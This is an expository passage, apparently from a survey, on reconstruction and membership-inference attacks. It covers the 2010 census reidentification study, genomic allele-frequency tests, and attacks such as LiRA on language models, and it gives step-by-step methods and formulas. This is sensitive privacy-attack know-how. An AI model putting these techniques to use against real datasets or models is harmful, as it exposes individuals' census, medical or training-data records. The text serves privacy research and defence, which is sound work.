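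Dinur and Nissim's second theorem describes a computationally feasible attack. It requires E to be well below √n and uses randomly chosen groups, the number of which grows only slightly faster than n. The user applies linear programming to find n numbers between 0 and 1 whose group totals fit the answers, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. Nearly all the resulting bits are correct.

The threshold is √n because a candidate list's mistakes mostly cancel out in a random group. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people, with as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. A random group will contain about half of those 1,000 people, and the candidate's count for the group will typically differ from the true one by about √1000/2, or 16. If the published answers are accurate to within two people, most questions about random groups will rule this candidate out. If they can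 be wrong by 100, which is √n here, hardly any will.

An error of 100 in a population of 10,000 is one percentage point, which many users could accept. An agency can therefore protect a limited number of answers with fairly little loss of accuracy. The error needed grows with the number of questions, because an attacker can combine more answers, and an agency cannot answer every question accurately and still protect the data. Differential privacy grew out of this result.

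The attacker in these theorems must know who belongs to each group. The review *Anonymization* notes that later researchers extended the attack to more natural statistics, such as regression results and tables that combine several attributes. Their attacker already knows everything about everyone except one sensitive attribute, which the review considers an important practical limitation. The review identifies only one successful attack of this kind on real, ready-made statistics, which was on the US census.

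### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Before making any tables from the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau swapped some households between areas to protect their privacy. It still considered the resulting file too sensitive to publish, so it gave researchers a 10 percent sample, altered further, that identified only areas of at least 100,000 people. But it also published tables from the full swapped file for individual census blocks, some of which had a single resident.

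In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Bureau staff, tested whether the file could be reconstructed from those tables. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. These give counts of people by sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, either for blocks or for tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks. Leaving out empty areas, the tables contain 5.0 billion independent statistics, or about 16 for every person in the country. The team wrote each statistic as an equation whose unknowns were the number of people of each type in each block, then used commercial software to find whole numbers that satisfied all the equations.

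One of their examples is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. One table shows one man aged 67 to 69, another shows one white man in that age range, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows that a man of that age lives on the block can therefore tell that the file records him as white and not Hispanic, although twelve of his fifteen neighbours are black. The tables also determine the other fifteen records.

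Block tables give exact ages only up to 21 and bands of mostly three to five years after that. When ages were compared using those bands, 283.6 million of the reconstructed records, or 91.9 percent, matched the Bureau's original, unswapped file on block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. The match rate was 46.6 percent when ages had to match exactly.

The team then tried to put names to the records. They took a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and ages, looked for a reconstructed record that matched each person's block, sex and age, and attached that record's race and Hispanic origin to the name. They checked the result against the person's actual census response. They did this with two lists. The first came from data that companies sold around 2010, which was often out of date or wrong. The second came from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

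| | Commercial list | Census list |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Matched to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Race and Hispanic origin correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of matches that were correct | 41.2% | 77.9% |

### What the critics could guess without an attack

American neighbourhoods are often racially uniform, so an outsider could get many of these answers right without reconstructing anything. The historian Steven Ruggles and his colleague David Van Riper made this case by simulating a random population. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes it more simply, by predicting that everyone has the majority race and ethnicity of their block. It calls this a "simple inference non-attack", because the Bureau publishes block data so that people can learn such things.

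Abowd and colleagues tested the majority guess themselves. It was right for 76.3 million people on the commercial list, nearly 8 million more than the reconstruction. On the census list, it was right 76.6 percent of the time, almost the same as the reconstruction. The large totals are therefore not evidence of a breach.

The team replied by looking at people for whom the majority guess is wrong. If someone's race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, an outsider who gets it right has probably learned it from that person's census form. The clearest cases are people who also have a unique combination of sex and age band in their block, where the tables allow only one set of records. If such a person had not answered the census, there would have been no record to match with their name.

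| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct, commercial list | Correct, census list |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common value in the block | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 20.9% | 20.2% |

There were about 3.4 million such people. Using the census list, the attack found a record for 2.4 million of them and was right in 2.3 million of those cases. Swapping had evidently moved many of the others' records to another block, so it protected some people but far from all.

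The attack worked best in very small blocks. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman had argued that reconstruction beats chance in blocks with fewer than ten residents, and Ruggles, in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, calls this her main substantive point. Abowd and colleagues found that the advantage also held in much larger blocks. In blocks of up to 99 people, more than half the inferences about residents outside the majority were correct, at least 32.6 percentage points better than the proportional guess.

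The statistician Krishnamurty Muralidhar raised a different objection, that many sets of records can fit the same tables. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, looked at one tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, which had 13 black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 in nine blocks. The tract table gives their exact ages (one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29) but not who lived in which block. There are

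13! / (1! × 7! × 2! × 2! × 1!) = 308,880

ways to assign those ages to the men, and the tables fit all of them equally well. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of the records of all 338 men in that age band and matched each one to an invented list of names. None of the 338 records received the same name every time, and on average two reconstructions agreed about only 16 percent of them.

In his example, only the exact ages vary. Abowd and colleagues calculated the largest possible difference between any two solutions when ages are grouped in bands. They found that 70 percent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, have only one solution. Across the country, at most 20.1 percent of records could differ between solutions. An attacker can do this calculation from the published tables alone, and so can tell which blocks they have solved.

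If a man is the only one in his age band on his block, the exact age a reconstruction gives him doesn't matter, because the attacker already knows his age and wants to learn his race. Muralidhar's point is stronger when several men share a band. In one block of his tract, only one of the dozen or so men in their late twenties was Asian. An attacker who knew all the men's exact ages could not tell from the tables which one was Asian.

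According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, there is no documented case of an outsider exposing an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Outsiders could not have known the 95 percent success rate until people with access to the confidential file measured it, though they could have estimated it with a small survey. Many people also don't regard their race as a secret, so revealing it may not harm them. Abowd and colleagues respond that the same method, applied to household tables, might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more residents than a lease allows, but they did not test this.

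They also ran the 2010 records through the differentially private system built for the 2020 census, which cut the attack's success rate for the most exposed group to about 22 percent, close to that of the proportional guess. Swapping half of all homes left the rate above 76 percent. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids adding noise, so the Bureau now plans to protect the 2030 census only by publishing less detail and withholding some figures (U.S. Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). Without noise, preventing reconstruction will depend on publishing too few figures for anyone to work out the individual records.

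### When a good prediction depends on one example

A census table is accurate if it describes the people who were counted. Developers judge a language model mainly by how well it predicts text it has not seen, so Dinur and Nissim's theorems don't apply to it directly. In principle, a model could predict new text very well and reveal nothing about any single training document. Whether it can in practice depends partly on how much of what it must learn appears in only one or two documents.

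Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019; conference version 2020) studies this for classification, where a learner trains on labelled examples and must label new ones. Feldman applies the with-and-without comparison to single labels. A learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label correctly but probably would not have done so without training on that example.

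For a small case, suppose the learner has 1,000 labelled photographs of insects and there are ten possible labels. A fifth of all insects belong to 400 rare species, each of which makes up one in 2,000 of the population. The chance that a given rare species appears exactly once among the photographs is

1000 × (1/2000) × (1999/2000)<sup>999</sup> ≈ 0.30

so about 121 of the 400 will. Suppose that knowing the other species doesn't help with these. A learner that refuses to rely on any single photograph must then guess their labels, and it will be wrong nine times in ten. The 121 species make up about 6.1 percent of future photographs, so the refusal costs about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

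The data may also contain useless photographs, such as blurred or mislabelled ones, or ones of insects so rare that the learner will never see another. With 100 of these, the learner has 221 labels that it has seen only once in their context, and it cannot tell from the data which 121 will matter. Memorising all of them does not reduce accuracy, because the useless ones will not come up again. The best learner therefore memorises the useless examples along with the useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, makes the same point about mislabelled and low-quality examples.

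Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. It adds a cost to the learner's expected error for every single example it fails to fit, equal to the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. It rests on several assumptions:

- The data come from many separate groups, and the label of one group gives no help with another.
- The learner does not know in advance how common each group is, and the frequencies have a long tail, meaning that rare groups together make up a substantial share of the population.
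- The learner's error, averaged over many such problems, must be close to the lowest possible.

If every insect species made up at least 1 percent of the population, each would appear about ten times or more in the photographs, and memorising any one photograph would do little to improve accuracy. Memorisation is also unnecessary if the developer will accept lower accuracy on rare groups.

Language has a long tail of details that rarely appear. The founding date of a small village may be in only one training document, and a model cannot answer a later question about it unless it has retained the date. An order number in somebody's email also appears once, and nothing about the number marks it as useless. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks, and found that removing the most memorised training examples reduced accuracy more than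 removing the same number at random. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Why irrelevant details may stay too

Feldman's theorem requires a learner to keep labels, which could be very short, but not the photographs. In 2021 Gavin Brown, Mark Bun, Feldman, Adam Smith and Kunal Talwar proved a stronger result in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They described prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must keep nearly all the information in many of its examples, including information irrelevant to the task.

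In one learning problem, each example is a long string of bits that belongs to a group. Members of a group have the same values at certain positions, and all their other bits are random. The learner must decide which group a new string belongs to. If it has seen only one member of a group, it cannot tell which of that member's bits are shared.

For example, strings might have 1,000 bits, with those in the same group sharing the same values at 200 positions, and the learner might have one example from each of about 1,000 groups. A new string will match the example from its own group at all 200 shared positions and at about half of the other 800, or about 600 in total. It will match an example from another group at about 500 positions, with a standard deviation of around 16. The closest of the thousand or so wrong examples will therefore match at only about 550 positions, so the learner will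 nearly always choose the right group.

If the learner saves space by keeping only 250 bits of each example, the right group scores about 150 and the others average 125, with a standard deviation of about 8. The best of a thousand wrong examples will also score about 150, so the learner will be wrong roughly half the time. Four-fifths of the bits in each example are irrelevant, but the learner cannot discard most of the string without losing too many of the relevant ones.

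Brown and colleagues proved that in such problems the trained model must contain information about its examples that grows in proportion to n × d, where n is the number of examples and d is the length of each. This holds for every training method and kind of model. Like Feldman's theorem, the result assumes near-optimal accuracy and a population with many groups that the learner sees only once. It also assumes that each group's shared bits are random, so general knowledge cannot replace them.

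Text only partly satisfies the last assumption. A model trained on millions of emails can predict most of a new one from general patterns, so it does not need to store a greeting or a routine apology. But general patterns cannot predict the digits of a telephone number or an unusual turn of phrase. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far these theoretical settings apply to more typical data. The theorem also concerns only the information that the weights contain, not the text that an attacker can extract.

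### How much a model can hold

A model that had to memorise every rare example would need enough capacity to store them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training models on random sequences. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a particular sequence better than chance only by storing information about it.

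The measurement works because better predictions allow shorter codes. Suppose a random sequence takes 704 bits to write down. If a trained model gives it a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, someone with the model needs only 100 bits to specify it, so the model must be storing the other 604. Adding up these savings over the whole training set gives the total memorised. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Their GPT-style models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights.

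Other measurements are lower. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach but used random labels and its own small models, and found 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, and measured 2.00 bits per adapter weight on one model. It describes its estimates as lower bounds, partly because training was short. The figure evidently depends on the type of model, the training and what the model has to store, so it is best treated as a range, from just under 1 bit per weight to about 4.

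Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) has about 8 billion weights, and Meta reported training it on more than 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

which is about 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training text, that is 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. At 0.78 bits per weight it is one bit for every 2,400. No model could reproduce a document from so little.

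But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Suppose a model needs an average of 3 bits per token to specify a kind of text it has never seen. Storing a 50-token passage in full then takes 150 bits, so 28.8 billion bits have room for 192 million such passages. Together they would contain 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.064 percent of the training text. A model could store all of these passages word for word and nothing about the rest, and it would still average 0.002 bits per token of training text.

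The true number must be much lower, because the same weights also hold grammar, general facts and everything else the model has learned. If 1 percent of the capacity went to exact passages, the model could hold 1.9 million of them. Personal details can take even less space. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so a millionth of the model's capacity could hold more than 800 of them. A low average therefore does not protect any particular person.

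The same arithmetic explains why reconstruction worked so well on the census. The 34 sets of tables supplied about 16 independent statistics for every person, and each person's record had only five short entries. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, has one weight for about every 1,900 training tokens. However many questions an attacker asks, the answers all come from those weights, so they cannot contain more information about the training text than the weights do.

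A small, private training set can contain less information than the model can store. Suppose a company trains an adapter with 20 million weights on 10 million tokens of its own email. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter can hold 40 million bits, while the emails, at 3 bits per token, contain about 30 million. The adapter has enough capacity to store every message, but whether it does depends on how long the company trains it and how often the text repeats.

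Capacity also limits how far Feldman's argument applies to a large model trained on trillions of tokens. The web contains far more rare details than the weights can hold, so the model cannot memorise them all, however useful they might be. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less about individual examples and relies more on general patterns. The experiments on deduplication suggest that a passage with many copies is more likely to be memorised. A passage that appears once may still be memorised if it is unusual enough that general patterns predict it badly.

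The theory thus predicts partial and uneven memorisation. The weights should hold almost nothing specific to most training documents, but they may hold a small share in full, possibly millions of passages. An attacker should be able to recover some of those passages but never the whole training set. Researchers cannot use these results to predict which passages are memorised, or find them from an average over the training set, so they have to test individual texts.

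## Membership inference, from genome tables to language models

Geneticists were comparing individual records with published averages years before large language models existed. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare people who have a disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls) at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are places where human DNA commonly varies. Most SNPs have two versions, or alleles. Many researchers used to publish how common each allele was among the cases, because an average over a thousand people seemed to reveal nothing about any one of them.

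*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that averages of genetic data across a study's participants can reveal whether a particular person took part. The attacker needs that person's genotype, perhaps from a discarded cup. If the averages cover only participants with a disease, a match also reveals that the person has it.

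### One person's trace in half a million averages

For each SNP j, the test uses three numbers. Y<sub>j</sub> is the share of the person's two copies that are allele A, so it is 0, 0.5 or 1. M<sub>j</sub> is the frequency of A in the published group, and Pop<sub>j</sub> is its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The test then compares two distances:

D<sub>j</sub> = |Y<sub>j</sub> − Pop<sub>j</sub>| − |Y<sub>j</sub> − M<sub>j</sub>|

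D<sub>j</sub> is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. Suppose A has a frequency of 0.30 in the reference population and 0.31 among the cases. For someone with one copy of A, D<sub>j</sub> is 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01, which is very slight evidence of membership. For someone with no copies it is −0.01, which is equally slight evidence against. The test combines all s SNPs in a t-statistic:

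T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

T should be near zero for an outsider and positive for a member.

Homer and colleagues were mainly interested in forensics, where investigators want to know whether a mixture left by many people contains a suspect's DNA. They mixed DNA from volunteers whose genotypes were public and measured the mixtures on commercial chips. In mixtures of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor they looked for, including some who supplied only about 0.2 percent of the DNA, and produced no false positives. It worked about as well with 50,000 SNPs as with 504,605. In two-person mixtures it also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker may need only a relative's genotype.

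A table of allele frequencies is, if anything, an easier target than a physical mixture, because it has less measurement error. Within days of the paper's publication in August 2008, the US National Institutes of Health took aggregate genotype data off its public web pages and made researchers apply for access. In 2018 it made most of these summaries public again, but kept the restrictions for studies that the submitting institutions considered sensitive.

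### How many averages it takes, and whether noise helps

An attacker can learn almost nothing from a single SNP. In a group of 1,000, someone with two copies of an allele whose usual frequency is 0.30 raises the group's frequency by only 0.0007, while chance differences in who else joined the study typically shift it by about 0.01. But these chance shifts go in random directions and partly cancel out over many SNPs, whereas the person's own data always shifts the frequency towards their genotype.

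Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, work this out for a score that is slightly simpler than T. Measure each of d independent attributes in units of its standard deviation. Let μ be the true population averages, a the published averages and z the target's record. The score is

Σ (a<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)(z<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)

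A high score means that the target differs from the population in the same directions as the published averages do. An outsider's score averages zero. A member's record makes up 1/n of each average in a group of n people, so a member's score averages d/n. If the published averages are typically off by α, an outsider's score has a standard deviation of about α√d. The gap between members and outsiders, in standard deviations, is therefore

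(d/n) / (α√d) = √d / (αn)

Even exact sample averages differ from the population averages by about 1/√n standard deviations, so the gap is √(d/n). The table gives this gap for a group of 1,000 people. For a common allele, an error of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3.5 percentage points.

| Independent attributes | Gap with exact averages | Gap with errors of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
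| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 500,000 | 22.4 | 7.1 |

Noise spreads out the outsiders' scores but does not lower the members' average. To lower it, the publisher would have to choose errors that cancel the sample's deviation from the population, and the publisher doesn't know the population's true averages. Gaucher and colleagues prove that when d exceeds n and the error is well below √d/n, the attack works however the publisher produced the figures. It wrongly flags an outsider with probability at most 1/(2n), and it very probably identifies at least one member. Differential privacy can deliver averages with errors of about √d/n at ε = 0.1, so there is little gap between the errors at which the attack works and those at which a formal guarantee is possible.

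Two earlier papers established most of this for genetic data. In *Genomic Privacy and Limits of Individual Detection in a Pool* (2009), Sriram Sankararaman and colleagues analysed the most powerful test on exact frequencies to help researchers work out how many SNPs they could safely publish. The test's power depends on the same ratio of SNPs to people. Catching 90 percent of members while wrongly flagging one outsider in a thousand requires a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations between the average scores of members and outsiders, which takes about 19 independent SNPs per participant. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so the number of independent SNPs on a chip is smaller than the total.

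Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, extended the attack to averages distorted by measurement error or deliberate noise. Their version also needs data on only one person drawn from the reference population, instead of on a large reference population. An attacker's limited background knowledge therefore offers less protection than one might hope.

### The same test on a language model

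An attacker who suspects that a model was trained on a certain text can use its loss as the measure of distance. Another model that was not trained on the text takes the place of the reference population:

L<sub>reference</sub>(x) − L<sub>target</sub>(x)

This has the same form as D<sub>j</sub>, and a positive value means the target predicts the text better than the reference model does. Without a reference, an attacker can only compare the target's loss with a fixed threshold, which flags texts that are easy to predict and misses difficult ones that the model trained on. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks applied one threshold to every record, and that setting it separately for each record works much better.

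Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced reference models, which they called shadow models, in 2017. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed the idea into the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). It has five steps:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, including the record in question, and trains many reference models on random halves of it. About half of these models see the record.
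2. The attacker computes the record's loss under every reference model.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the losses from models that saw the record and another to the losses from models that didn't.
4. The attacker computes the record's loss under the target model and divides its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.
5. The attacker calls the record a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold, which sets the rate of false positives.

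Suppose the record's loss averages 2.90 under the models that saw it and 3.00 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the target's loss is 2.91, the ratio is

e<sup>−0.02</sup> / e<sup>−1.62</sup> ≈ 5

so this loss is about five times as likely if the target trained on the record. An attacker who thought membership a 50 percent chance should now put it at 83 percent. One who thought it a 1 percent chance should put it at about 5 percent.

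Training on random halves lets one set of reference models serve for every record, but training even one large language model takes a great deal of compute. One variant uses only reference models that did not see the record and checks whether the target model's loss is unusually low for a non-member. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that the full version gives a stronger signal but takes more compute. Most early work on large language models avoided reference models or used a single existing model as the reference.

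### Early successes that came from dates

Researchers usually score such attacks by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 for guessing). Around 2023 and 2024, several papers reported AUCs above 0.7 for attacks on large pretrained models. The researchers could not retrain those models, so they used texts from before the training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members.

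Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks without that difference in dates. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, whose training collection, the Pile, is public and comes with a held-out portion from the same sources. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model on Wikipedia articles. For the last column, they replaced the held-out articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, while the members all date from before March 2020.

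| What the attack measures | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss compared with a reference model's | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Probability of the least likely tokens | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss relative to the text's compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Loss compared with slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

When the non-members are newer than the members, the attacks mostly detect that an article is about recent events or uses recent terms. Homer and colleagues had warned of the equivalent mistake in genetics, where the test may be detecting ancestry if the reference population's ancestry differs from the group's. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed the problem more directly. Their classifiers had no access to the model, yet they beat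 published attacks on the test sets used to evaluate those attacks.

In the controlled comparison, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 in any domain except computer code, where the best reached about 0.7. Duan and colleagues attribute the attacks' weak performance partly to pretraining, which uses a huge dataset and usually passes over it about once. On another set of models, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

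They also blamed the overlap between members and non-members. In several domains, more than 30 percent of the seven-token runs in an average held-out text also occurred in the training data. When they kept only held-out texts with little overlap, the AUC of one attack on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But this selection makes non-members unlike members, just as choosing newer articles does, so the higher figure isn't a better measurement of the attack.

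The attacks were also brittle. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of ordinary non-members, the reference-based attack flagged fewer than 1 percent of members in which one token had been changed at random. A typo in the attacker's copy could therefore make the attack miss a document that the model had trained on. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they could not establish that dates explained all of the earlier success.

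### What thousands of reference models can detect

The earlier attacks may have failed only because they were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA at full strength. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million pages. Members and non-members therefore differed only by chance, which removed the problem with dates.

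Using more reference models improved the attack, but the gains shrank. Against a model with 140 million weights, the AUC was 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2 percent. Hayes and colleagues therefore used 128 for their main experiments. They trained each target model for one pass over the data (one epoch), with about 20 training tokens per weight, a standard recommendation for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

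| Weights in the target model | AUC after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All the results are better than guessing but below 0.7, and they don't rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal vulnerability because they had scaled the data with the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may be one reason for the uneven results. When they gave every model the same 8.3 million pages instead, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

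Repetition mattered much more. Training a 44-million-weight model once on the full set gave an AUC of 0.620, while training it twice on half the set, for the same number of tokens, gave 0.744. In a longer run of the 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. The first figure is lower than the 0.683 in the table, probably because the learning rates differed. Trained on only about 524,000 pages, the same kind of model reached 0.864 after two epochs and almost 1 after thirteen. An attack that does poorly against pretraining can therefore succeed almost perfectly against training for many epochs on a small collection.

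Removing duplicates hardly changed the AUC (0.680 compared with 0.683), but this was a weak test because the procedure removed only about 4 percent of C4. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found that deduplication made their attacks less successful.

The theory of published averages fits these results only loosely. The 140-million-weight model had about 20 weights for every page it trained on. If each weight were an independent average, members would score about 4.5 standard deviations above non-members, but an AUC of 0.683 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.7. Weights depend on one another, and LiRA uses only one number from each model, so counting weights gives a poor estimate of the risk. The ratio is still useful for a rough comparison between models. At the same page length, Llama 3 8B has only about one weight for every five pages it trained on, so a typical page that it saw once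 should be harder to detect than one in these experiments, though a page with many copies may not be.

### Unstable decisions about individual records

An AUC averages over many records, but a person usually wants to know about one. Hayes and colleagues tested how consistently LiRA recognised the same page across models. They used 64 target models per page, all trained on that page but otherwise on different random halves of the data. On average, LiRA had a 54.3 percent chance of classifying a page correctly, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points between models. For many pages, a different order of training data could reverse the decision.

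The pages that were easier to detect tended to be longer, to contain rarer words and to come late in training, when the model had less time to forget them. Among the 1,000 pages with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, compared with half of the whole pool. Although these 713 pages were detectable, none was practical to extract.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found similar instability in classifiers of images and shopping records. They ran the attack twelve times on one set of images, changing only the random seeds. Any two runs agreed on about half of the images that either flagged. The twelve runs flagged 4,833 images at least once, but only 367 every time. The ranking of images from most to least vulnerable was much more stable, so LiRA is better at finding high-risk groups than at deciding whether a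 particular record was in the training data.

### How far to trust a positive result

Suppose an attack correctly flags 1 percent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-members. Given 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, it flags 50 members and 5 non-members. Its precision, the share of flagged records that are members, is 50/55, or about 91 percent.

If only 1 percent of the candidates are members, the attack flags 1 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members. Precision falls to about 9 percent, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. For any share π of members, it is

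π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the rate at which the attack flags members and FPR the rate at which it flags non-members.

Nearly all published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes an attack's positive results look more convincing than they may be in practice. In Hayes and colleagues' test, half the pool was in the training data, and 287 of the 1,000 pages that LiRA ranked highest were non-members. With the same error rates but only 1 percent of the pool in the training data, about 2 or 3 percent of the pages it flagged would be members.

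Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA under conditions closer to a real attack. They trained the target models with standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images, and sometimes started from a model already trained on other images. They also set the threshold using only the reference models, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's training data and so can't use it to tune the attack. The table gives LiRA's average precision on one standard set of images at a target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

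| How the target was trained | Half are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| More protection against overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Also starting from a pretrained model | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The better-trained models also classified new images slightly more accurately, so this protection did not make them less useful. Precision varied widely between targets, partly because a threshold that suited the reference models did not always suit the target. The attack also found only a small share of members at these settings, from about 4 percent in the first row to less than 0.1 percent in the last. These experiments did not include language models, but base rates affect the precision of any attack.

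The right base rate depends on what the attacker knows. A random adult's chance of being in a particular hospital's records may be far below 1 percent. A colleague who has seen someone enter the hospital every week might reasonably start at 90 percent, and even a weak attack can then remove most of the remaining doubt.

### Models fine-tuned on small collections

Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, and Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that membership is easiest to detect under these conditions. If the base model is public, the attacker can also use it as a reference model instead of training one. The risk still varies a great deal between fine-tuned models.

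*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests membership inference on Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. The study compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's fine-tuning data with 10,000 held-out pairs. The average loss was 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, but the losses overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.539. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members, the attack correctly flagged 1.46 percent of members. Its precision at that threshold is 59 percent if half the candidates are members, but about 1.5 percent if only 1 in 100 is a member.

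Rewording the questions and answers before the attack gave almost the same AUC, 0.540. An attacker may therefore not need the exact wording, although one did in Duan and colleagues' test with random tokens. Nemecek and colleagues did not train reference models, so an attack that uses them might do better.

Shailesh K (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, obtained much higher figures on a model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The model had 600 million weights and trained five times on 1,000 texts from one source, such as Wikipedia or a programming site. The attack hid between 5 and 50 percent of each text and measured the model's loss in restoring the hidden words. It then gave these losses and some measurements from inside the model to a classifier trained on other texts whose membership was known.

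Averaged over six sources, the attack had an AUC of 0.878 and identified 27.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. An attacker without membership labels from the target could train the classifier on three substitute models and still reach an AUC of 0.858. Using loss alone gave an AUC between 0.647 and 0.705, depending on the source.

These results probably overstate the risk somewhat, because the test used non-members chosen for having little overlap with members, and the same selection greatly raised the AUC in Duan and colleagues' experiment. But the small collection and repeated training would also make members easier to detect, and the study does not separate their effect from that of the selection.

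### Adding up evidence over a dataset or a person

Weak signals from many documents can combine into a strong one, as they do with SNPs. An AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations between the mean scores of members and non-members. Averaging the scores of m independent documents widens the gap to 0.14 × √m standard deviations. With about 950 documents, the gap reaches 4.4, which is enough to detect 90 percent of the document sets used in training while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of those that were not. This assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the developer used either all of the documents or none.

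Pratyush Maini and colleagues applied this idea in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). A data owner supplies the suspect documents and a comparable set that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts. The method combines the scores of many membership attacks and tests whether the combined scores differ between the two sets. It distinguished training from held-out portions of the Pile with no false positives. Haritz Puerto and colleagues found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that attacks that fail on single passages can succeed on long documents and collections. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey, lists further work on whole datasets.

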